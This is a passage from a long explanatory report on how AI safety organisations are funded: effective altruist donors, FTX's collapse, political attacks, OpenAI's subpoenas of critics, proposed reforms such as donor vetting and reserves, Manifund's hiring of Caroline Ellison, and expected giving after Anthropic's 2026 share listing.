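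Safety researchers usually answer that an idea's origin or funding does not make it false. Many people who share the concern did not need the donors' money. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed a statement calling for work to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, along with hundreds of other researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had taken money from Open Philanthropy and FTX, but neither man owed his career to either funder. Researchers also reply that the donors funded the work because governments and universities would not.

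That is a good answer to anyone who says the danger is invented, but a weaker one to Ahmed and colleagues, because donors can decide which questions a field studies without deciding the answers. Some of the clearest evidence comes from people who are more worried about AI than the donors are. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has written that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence with AI companies. If she is right, the donors have shaped the field by leaving out radical proposals as well as work on present-day harms.

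Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, has complained of growing misconceptions about what it funds and why. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* he also defends quiet work, attributing most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. He mentions government safety institutes, export controls on chips and the draft European code of practice for AI models. He thinks public argument is only a small part of what is needed. People who share his concerns will probably find this sensible, but a critic will take it as confirmation that a small group has had a large effect on policy without much public notice.

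### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Americans distrusted AI because of a campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks was alleging a $1 billion plot by a network that Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz had financed. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes more than $1 billion of their funding to a handful of donors, names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest, and calls the movement "top down".

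The $1 billion figure is plausible as a total for many years of grants, but most of the money did not pay for publicity. In 2021, for example, most of Open Philanthropy's AI money went to two university centres. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave roughly $30 million for AI safety, which would be about 3% of the total, and it had made no grants for three years when Sacks wrote.

To show that the campaign had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The same polling, published in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. An American publicity campaign is unlikely to explain why the Dutch were less positive than the Americans. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears were about cheating,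 bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If the donors did spend $1 billion on making Americans afraid of extinction, it seems to have had little effect.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Adelstein added that a risk shouldn't be dismissed because rich people consider it serious. Sacks had interests of his own. His firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology companies, and he had long opposed regulating them.

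His charge was mainly about donor influence, and it has some merit, because a few people do fund most of these organisations. The FTX case did not strengthen that argument, but putting the name of Bankman-Fried, a convicted criminal, beside Moskovitz's made legal donations sound like part of a fraud. Trump's officials returned to the theme in the autumn of 2026.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had meanwhile begun using subpoenas to find out who funded its critics. Musk was suing to stop it from becoming a conventional company, and several non-profits also opposed the change. According to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025), a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, in August 2025. Encode received one as well. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups, according to Futurism, including the San Francisco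 Foundation, a local charity with no obvious link to effective altruism.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode, which had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said it was looking for funders who "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". According to Futurism, these might include Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and the Anthropic investors Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

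Moskovitz's shares had therefore become a reason to suspect the groups he might support. OpenAI demanded far more than a list of donors, though a company may fairly ask whether a rival is paying its critics, and a non-profit that lobbies for new laws should expect questions about its donors. OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, for all its communications with journalists and others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, denied ever speaking to Musk or taking his money. Calvin said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this".

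OpenAI offered little public evidence for its suspicions. Joshua Achiam, one of its senior staff, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great". In a related dispute that August, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI was investigating whether competitors were paying for criticism. It did not object to taking effective altruist money as such, having once accepted a good deal of it.

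### Dropping the label

Many people and organisations responded by distancing themselves from effective altruism. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the label and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". She is married to Karnofsky, who had recently joined Anthropic. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the company's first investors.

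She may well have been sincere about her own views, since plenty of people give to charity and worry about AI without ever calling themselves effective altruists. But a reader who knew nothing else would have been misled about how closely the company's founders and early backers were connected to the movement. She could have said that she didn't use the label but that many people around her had.

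Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, says that scandals, above all Bankman-Fried's, prompted many effective altruists to renounce the name. The late 2023 survey of members partly supports this, since nearly a third had stopped using the name. Open Philanthropy also changed its vocabulary, renaming its "longtermism" grants "global catastrophic risks" grants in 2023. In April 2024 it paid Rethink Priorities $88,240 to test public responses to different ways of branding effective altruism and longtermism, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*.

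An AI safety group can have good reasons to drop the "effective altruism" label. Its staff may come from outside the movement, and the label doesn't describe the group's work. A group that studies how to test AI models has no need to take a position on malaria or animal welfare. But it is a problem when officials or journalists cannot find out whose money and ideas are behind a recommendation. Whatever they called their philosophy, Horizon's fellows would have attracted less suspicion if every senator's office had told visitors who paid the fellows.

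### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025, a week or so after Sacks's attack, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The timing was a coincidence. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says its leaders had debated a new name that February, hired a naming agency and shown the result to staff in October.

Open Philanthropy said it renamed itself Coefficient Giving mainly because it now worked for many donors, while outsiders still took it for another name for Good Ventures. The word "open" also no longer fit. In its early years the organisation published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, which became impractical as it grew. People also confused it with better-known organisations. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the announcement on the EA Forum, mentions journalists who thought it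 was part of OpenAI and applicants who thought it belonged to George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

Spending figures support the main reason. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025. In Smith's (2026) interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger put the organisation's 2025 spending at about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's, which would be roughly $900 million. Other donors therefore supplied perhaps a quarter of the money that year. Coefficient Giving also had reason to expect many more donors, because Anthropic's staff were likely to give.

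Neither of the two public statements about Coefficient Giving's new name mentions effective altruism or FTX. In its announcement on the EA Forum, though, the organisation asked whether its relationship with effective altruism would change, answered "Nope", and said it would keep funding the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar groups.

This was selective, but it would be unfair to call it a cover-up. The old name had never included "effective altruism", the forum post was public, and the organisation openly gave its former name. It also kept describing how it chose causes, a method that anyone familiar with the movement would recognise. Berger was more candid when Smith asked him about the label in September 2026. He said it had "a lot of baggage" and had taken many reputational hits, but that using evidence and reason to help others was still central to Coefficient Giving's work. He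 added that many of its staff came from outside the movement. If the label's reputation played any part in the renaming, the public statements should have said so.

A less noticed change may matter more for scrutiny. Each of Coefficient Giving's programmes is now a fund with its own page, which lists featured grants and the donors who agree to be named, and the funds no longer share a central database. Critics of Open Philanthropy had relied on its unusually complete public records to add up its grants. If donors can fund AI policy work anonymously and outsiders find it harder to total the grants, reporters may have more trouble than Politico did finding out who is funding a Senate fellow.

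## Proposals for vetting donors and spreading funding

AI safety organisations receive far more money than they did before FTX failed, but most of it still comes through Coefficient Giving. A group that depends on one funder would still face many of the same problems if that funder disappeared.

### AI safety funding since 2022

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
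| Coefficient Giving | No comparable figure | $46 million | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $33 million | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $5–6 million | $5–6 million | $5–6 million | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| FTX Future Fund | About $32 million | None | None | None | None |

The rows do not all count the same things. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 onwards come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Its 2023 figure is an outside estimate that used a narrower definition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2022 figure, from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, covers only AI, while its figures for later years include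 some other causes.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a fuller list of funders for 2025, with grants totalling about $566 million. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of that, or 72%, compared with about four-fifths of a shorter list in 2021. In the bulletin's forecasts for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54% of about $1.85 billion. But the forecasts include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, based on a hiring page that Longview has since removed. Without those two, Coefficient Giving's share would be 71%, almost the same as in 2025.

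Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of the money.

Other funders together more than made up for the loss of FTX's AI grants, but only after about three years. Longtermist and existential-risk grants were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, according to a comment on *Historical EA funding data* (2025). Then Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose by $183 million in one year, almost six times what the Future Fund had committed to AI. Before that increase, AI safety work faced other constraints besides money. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, and that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

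People who needed small grants waited longer. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. The gap began to close in 2026, too late to help people who had left the field in 2023 after losing FTX grants. That year, the training organisation BlueDot Impact made well over 1,000 grants, averaging about $7,000 each.

### Whether the movement funds itself

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists increasingly spend their money on their own privileged subculture. It reports that nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, while about $150 million went to global health.

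Those figures come from Foerster's *EA Grants Database* (2026), which uses a script to collect the grants that funders publish. Coefficient Giving's own figures allow a rough check. Its AI fund lists $324 million for 2025, and its GCR Opportunities Fund, for work on catastrophic risks more broadly, lists $85 million. Coefficient Giving also reports $65 million for biosecurity, bringing the total to $474 million. The opportunities fund's total was $97 million before a revision in September 2026, which would bring the sum to $486 million.

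Jacobin's $490 million therefore looks about right, but it covers more than AI safety. The AI fund accounts for about two-thirds of it, and most of the rest went to pandemic prevention and general work on catastrophic risks. The $840 million is also at least $160 million less than Coefficient Giving says it directed that year, so the true proportions could differ.

Even a correct total for AI safety grants would not show that effective altruists were funding one another. Cancer charities mostly pay cancer researchers, and few people object. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Bringing in mathematicians would make the field less insular.

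Jacobin's case is stronger on training and recruitment. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot, which pays people to move into AI safety, where many will work for groups that Coefficient Giving funds. Coefficient Giving was also an early funder of MATS, a research training programme, which reports that more than 80% of its former trainees work full-time in the field. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined its staff. Such programmes may be useful, but when the same network trains people, employs them and judges their work, outsiders need evidence of quality from outside it.

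Jacobin also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, citing Anthropic's high valuation. That valuation reflects the profits investors expect Anthropic to make from selling AI. It does not show whether independent researchers have enough money to check the company's safety claims.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A group can lose its main funder without any fraud or market crash. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of Open Philanthropy's annual grants. These included invertebrate welfare and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Much of the rationalist community around LessWrong also lost access to Good Ventures' money.

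Reputation was part of the reason. Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum that if "the brand" (apparently effective altruism's) were less toxic, "maybe you wouldn't have just one foundation like us to negotiate with". He also described other burdens, such as the time and energy needed to answer for grants he did not believe in. Both problems are worse for a dominant funder, because it has nobody to share the criticism with.

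Good Ventures kept funding AI safety overall, and the grants it funded there soon grew, but groups in the areas it left had few other places to apply. An organisation can study a donor's finances thoroughly and still not foresee that the donor will lose interest or tire of defending it.

Moskovitz has since supported some of this community through other channels. In 2026 he gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform run by Habryka's organisation. Other people assess the applications there, so he may find it easier to support projects without vouching for each one.

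### New funders and new ways of giving

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended $63 million for 114 organisations, about twice the top of its forecast. It had twelve part-time assessors, so no single grantmaker's opinion decided an application, but Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied all the money. Lightcone Commons, which has a similar process with 15 assessors, expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also its largest named funders. Using many assessors protects applicants from one grantmaker's bad judgement, but they could still lose funding if either donor stopped giving.

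Manifund, a charity founded in 2023, revived the Future Fund's practice of regranting, but it publishes its regrantors' decisions. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The success is impressive, but Manifund chose it while raising money for the programme, and one example does not show how the average regrant turned out.

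Some newer foundations bring in money from other donors. Astralis, based in Britain and Sweden, pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. It expected to raise about $100 million in 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to another fund. Schmidt Sciences, financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025.

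Governments now pay for some research too, often with private partners. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work through the AI Forge programme. An earlier National Science Foundation programme was worth $20 million, but Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it. Government funding can continue when a private donor goes bankrupt, but it can also end after an election or a budget cut.

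AI companies have been less reliable funders. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund named its most recent grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. The chipmaker Nvidia has since promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Such gifts are useful for expensive experiments, but depending on them would be awkward for a group that investigates AI companies.

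### Background checks and limits on one donor's share

Background checks on donors are the most obvious reform to propose after FTX. A charity can ask where a donor's money comes from, search for lawsuits and regulatory action, find out whether the donor's company has a working board and a finance chief, and call its former employees. At FTX, such checks would have raised doubts but probably would not have uncovered the fraud.

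Spending a few days vetting a donor makes sense before accepting $5 million, but not before accepting $500. Small charities could share the work by letting one organisation investigate a donor for all of them, provided it does not depend on that donor's money. But a shared check can also spread a mistake, as when people trusted FTX because Sequoia had invested.

Effective Ventures adopted stricter checks after the collapse, and Astralis accepts money only from donors who qualify under a written policy. Little public evidence shows how many other safety groups investigate their donors. Some may do so privately, but outsiders cannot tell which ones do without published policies.

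Limiting any one donor's share of an organisation's income also protects it when honest donors lose money or change their minds. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, with $1.2 million (60%) coming from its largest donor and $800,000 from others. A strict 40% limit would let it accept only about $533,000 from the largest donor, leaving an income of $1.33 million. The group would have to cut its budget by a third immediately to avoid the risk of losing more later.

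Few groups would accept that, and accepting would usually be a mistake if their work is valuable. The large donor could more realistically reward groups that find other funders. Tallinn did something like this when he offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders gave another $10 million.

Some groups already have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the technical research group, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It does not say how much each gave, so one may still provide most of the money. The research organisation Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Support Us*. In October 2026 it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, roughly 50 times the $451,000 it received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch AI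 has more than one large funder, but it could not continue at its present size without Coefficient Giving.

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview is now closing, offered a partial remedy. It had more than 2,000 donors, and some of the money went to groups that wanted to show they were independent of industry and the largest funders.

### Cash reserves and payment up front

Reserves give an organisation time to find another donor or close in an orderly way. Suppose the same $2 million group has six months' spending ($1 million) in the bank. When its largest donor stops giving, its income falls to $800,000 a year and it starts losing $100,000 a month. The table shows how long it would last in different circumstances.

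| What happens after the donor leaves | Cash available | Loss per month | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays the same | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 months |
| It must also repay $600,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4 months |
| It cuts spending by a quarter at once | $1 million | $58,000 | 17 months |
| It cuts spending by a quarter and repays $600,000 | $400,000 | $58,000 | 7 months |

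The $600,000 is half of what the donor gave in a year. If a bankruptcy estate demanded the whole $1.2 million, the group would owe more than it had. Reserves that seem generous for coping with a donor's departure can therefore be far too small to cover repayment if the donor turns out to be a fraudster.

An organisation may also be unable to spend much of the money it holds. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote in 2026 that it held $6–8 million, but most of this belonged to particular donors' accounts or projects. Its unrestricted assets were about $400,000, enough for three to six months.

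The main drawback of reserves is that a group can't spend that money on its work. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and grow, and powerful AI may come soon. This favours spending quickly, but a group that expands with its main funder's encouragement has more salaries to pay if the money stops. Funders who want fast growth should also offer to pay for larger reserves.

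Paying grants up front protects grantees against broken promises like the Future Fund's. Solvent donors can also fail to pay. According to the bulletin, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived.

Up-front payment gives the donor less control over poor work and doesn't protect the grantee if the money was stolen. It can increase the grantee's risk, because a group that receives three years' funding at once may face a claim for all of it. Large donors seem to prefer instalments. Coefficient Giving approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and the $22.7 million that Epoch AI recorded in October appears to be the first third. A reasonable compromise would be for donors to pay a year in advance and give grantees at least a year's notice before ending support.

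### Independent boards, whistleblowers and publicity

A board is more likely to question a donor if most of its members don't work for the donor or depend on the donor's money. Effective Ventures replaced both its boards after the collapse. But outside members may know little about AI, and anyone who knows the field has probably worked with its main funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows how hard it is to find outside reviewers. In 2026 it set up a panel of nine organisations to comment on disputed grants. Four are named publicly, and one of those, FAR.AI, also receives money from the fund. The panel's advice may still be useful, but it cannot block a grant and is not an independent check.

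Coefficient Giving has reduced the number of people who must approve a grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. Applicants get quicker answers, but fewer people may notice a conflict of interest like the one over Wytham Abbey. Extra checks for very large grants and for grants to close associates would remove most of that risk without delaying other grants.

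A whistleblowing channel would let people report a donor's conduct. In 2018, someone outside the leaders' circle could have kept a dated record of the complaints about Bankman-Fried and compared them. That person could then have shown them to anyone considering a job at the FTX Foundation in 2021. Whoever keeps such a record would need a salary that does not depend on the donors concerned.

Such a channel can also carry mistaken or malicious accusations, and a charity that passes one on may be sued for defamation. The accused donor should have a chance to answer before the charity acts. So far, the field seems to have done more for whistleblowers at AI companies than for people with complaints about donors. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a grantee of Beckers's foundation, supports company insiders.

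Not making celebrities of donors has the fewest drawbacks of these reforms. An organisation can thank a donor and publish the amount without presenting the donor as a moral example. It may lose some donations, because publicity attracts other rich people and some donors want recognition. But praising Bankman-Fried for his modest car did not make his grants more useful, and it made the scandal much more embarrassing for the movement.

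Organisations can also say too little about their donors. Lightcone Commons named most of its first funders and their contributions when it launched, but it later removed most of the amounts from its website, which no longer mentions two anonymous donors. Epoch AI's plain list of names, dates and sums is a better model because it shows who pays for the work without praising them.

### Taking money from suspect donors

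The case for taking a suspect donor's money is that a charity will probably spend it better than the donor would. If a casino owner offers $1 million for AI safety research, refusing it will not close any casinos. On this view, a charity that turns down useful money puts its own moral comfort ahead of the people the money could have helped.

This argument does not apply to stolen money, which belongs to the victims. It applies better to a donor with a bad character or record but a lawful fortune. Many cases fall between these two, because a charity often has to decide while an accusation is unproven.

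A rough calculation shows why a charity may be too willing to accept a risky gift. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will have to repay a $1 million gift in full and spend another $150,000 on lawyers. The expected cost is $115,000, so the gift still leaves it $885,000 better off on average. On this basis, it should accept unless the chance of repayment is above about 87%.

The calculation omits two important harms. A demand for repayment usually comes after the charity has spent the money, and can force it to close. Much of the reputational damage also falls on other organisations. A charity that considers only its own finances will therefore take more suspect money than is good for its field.

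Charities also lend donors respectability. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 2019 that a university that takes a criminal's money should at least keep the gift anonymous, so that the donor gains no public credit. He was writing about the MIT Media Lab, which had accepted money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he thought this was a mistake even with anonymity. The secrecy made the scandal worse when journalists uncovered it. A charity should probably refuse any gift it would be ashamed to disclose.

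### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

Manifund faced a similar choice over a hire rather than a gift. On 11 September 2026 it revealed that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. According to *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), she started a trial on 13 July and became a full-time employee on 10 August. Until the announcement she had dealt with Manifund's users as "Carol", the name still listed beside Chen's on the post.

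Chen gave several reasons. He liked her writing and believed in redemption, and she had admitted her guilt, helped creditors and completed her sentence. He needed capable staff, and she had built a tool that found transactions wrongly recorded in Manifund's database, with errors in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had given early money to his previous company, Manifold Markets, and paid for a retreat that drew him into effective altruism.

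That last reason illustrates the worry about suspect donors. Nearly four years after FTX collapsed, gratitude for its gifts still influenced a charity's decision about one of the people responsible for the fraud. Chen was open about this, and gratitude is a decent feeling, but the money came from FTX's customers, who had a better claim to it.

Critics objected within hours. Cate Hall commented that the decision "shows truly terrible judgment" and would probably harm many other effective altruist organisations. Another commenter thought most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her. She had not wanted a public announcement during a trial period that might have ended after a month.

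The pseudonym is harder to defend than the hiring. Chen apologised for a "minor deception" but still thought using the pseudonym had been right, because famous people often work under other names. That may be reasonable for an author, but Manifund holds other people's money, and its donors might well have wanted to know that someone convicted of misusing customers' deposits was working on its financial records. Manifund could have told its larger donors in confidence or kept her away from financial systems during the trial. It does publish its finances and source code, so outsiders can inspect some of her work.

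A legal dispute with FTX's bankruptcy estate made the decision look worse. Piancey (2026) reported both stories in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. Chen explained that $500,000 of the disputed $1.5 million was a Future Fund grant that let successful traders on Manifold choose charities to support. The other $1 million is probably the fund's investment in Manifold Markets. Manifund had distributed most of the grant over about two years and offered to return the rest, but the case was still going on.

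Zach Robinson responded publicly for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Chen called the Centre's actions "entirely reasonable", apologised for making life harder for its staff and hoped to regain its trust. He stressed that Manifund was a small organisation that did not represent the whole movement. He considered giving Manifund some of his own money to settle the lawsuit, and set up a poll on what Manifund should do. He was open to returning the full grant if the community would then accept Manifund working with Ellison.

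Hall's prediction has proved partly right. In November Jacobin put a photograph of Ellison at the top of its article about Coefficient Giving's spending, although Chen says Coefficient Giving has never given Manifund a grant. Interest in her was high that month because of *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX. In *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*, Derschowitz (2026) told Ellison's story to readers of the women's magazine Marie Claire. The damage to Manifund itself is less clear. It had moved about $7 million by 1 November, more than in all of 2025, but donors may have given most of that before they knew whom it had hired.

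People who have served their sentences need to be able to work, and a rule that nobody from FTX may ever join a charity would be cruel. Ellison could have worked in a job with no connection to donors' money, or at Manifund after it had settled with the estate and told its donors. Chen instead made a decision that also harmed organisations he had not consulted, as leaders of the movement had done when they vouched for Bankman-Fried.

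## Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

The richest new donors that AI safety organisations can expect work at Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, about 60 times the roughly $1.85 billion forecast for all AI safety grants in 2026.

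Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the value of the leading American AI firms could increase intended giving across all causes by at least $37 billion a year. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would match the whole field's forecast for 2026.

Anthropic's founders and staff will probably give some of their money to effective altruist or AI safety organisations, because many of them were interested in effective altruism or AI risk before they were rich. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, remembers discussing which charities could do the most good with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Amodei's involvement in the movement dates back to 2008. Staff have reportedly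 suggested that they will give to effective altruist organisations.

People interested in effective altruism do not always give to AI safety. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about whether to give $10,000 to a tuberculosis charity or to one that vaccinated children. Charities in other fields are preparing for donations from Anthropic's founders and staff too. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to supply many more of them with the mobile phones they need to receive the cash. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will soon give to a government savings scheme for American children.

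### Promised, transferred and spent

Most of the sums in the news are promises. The table separates them from money that donors have already handed over.

| Source | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | About $112 billion at the offer price | Promised |
| Anthropic's staff | Billions of dollars, plus the company's match | Partly promised, partly in donation accounts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, about $55–75 billion | Promised, subject to stockholders' approval |
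| OpenAI Foundation | About $220 billion in OpenAI shares | Owns the shares and has committed $25 billion |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic shares reportedly worth about $500 million | Transferred to a non-profit in 2025 |

Public pledges to give away a fortune are usually not legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors.

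Staff have a stronger reason to give early, because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with new shares. In early job advertisements, it offered three shares for every one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity. It later advertised a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. Under the early terms, someone with 100,000 shares could give away 50,000 and the company would add 150,000, so charities would receive shares worth $16.6 million at the offer price. Under the later terms, the same person could give 25,000 and charities would receive 50,000, worth about $4.2 million.

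The company's other shareholders pay for the match, because each new share reduces the fraction of Anthropic they own. Anthropic included a non-cash expense for these gifts in the figures it gave to prospective investors, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

Many employees give through donor-advised funds. The donor gives shares to a charity that runs such accounts, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The donor cannot take the shares back, but American law sets no deadline for passing the money on, so shares can stay in an account without funding any research.

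The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic itself. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large gifts to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. In late October, Anthropic had still not decided who would receive the money or govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Anthropic does its own safety research, so outside safety groups may get little from the fund.

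The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is further ahead because it already owns its shares. These are about 26% of the company, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protection against AI's risks, which it calls "AI resilience". Its AI grants in 2026 are forecast to total $250 million, or 1% of that commitment.

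Spending the money well will also require enough grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they had $1.85 billion a year to distribute, each would be responsible for $31–62 million on average. FTX's Future Fund also had few staff for the money it gave away, and it relied heavily on personal contacts. Unless the number of grantmakers grows quickly, the new donors may be tempted to rely on personal contacts too.

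### The flotation and the limits on selling

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share on 18 November and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. XTB's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and lenders have a right to receive later. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Pollard calls the valuation a record, but SpaceX had listed at $1.77 trillion in June.

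The founders sold about 24 million shares in the offering for roughly $2 billion, so they already have cash they could donate. Most other insiders have to wait because of lock-up agreements, which are common in flotations and stop insiders from selling all at once and pushing the price down.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports the timetable for share sales set out in Anthropic's prospectus. On the first day, staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Four more batches of 303 to 353 million shares become available for sale between 15 December and 2 February, and 1.7 billion more shortly after the company publishes its annual results. These batches include outside investors' shares. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring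 2027, so the largest staff gifts to charities are unlikely before then.

Shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, reducing the value of the founders' pledge from about $150 billion to $119 billion. That drop of about $31 billion is nearly 17 times what AI safety was expected to receive in all of 2026.

As more shares become free to sell, the price may fall further. Donors and charities will be among the sellers, because a charity has to turn shares into cash before it can pay anyone. The $112 billion is therefore a paper value, like the Future of Life Institute's $665 million in Shiba Inu tokens. Anthropic's shares are far easier to sell than those tokens, but the founders still could not sell 1.3 billion shares in a few weeks at the market price.

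### What a fall in AI shares would do

Suppose a funder has $700 million in AI shares and $300 million in cash and government bonds. If AI shares fall by 80%, its shares will be worth $140 million. Together with the other $300 million, that leaves $440 million, less than half of what it had.

| Portion of the $1 billion in AI shares | Left after a 50% fall | Left after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
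| 20% | $900 million | $840 million |
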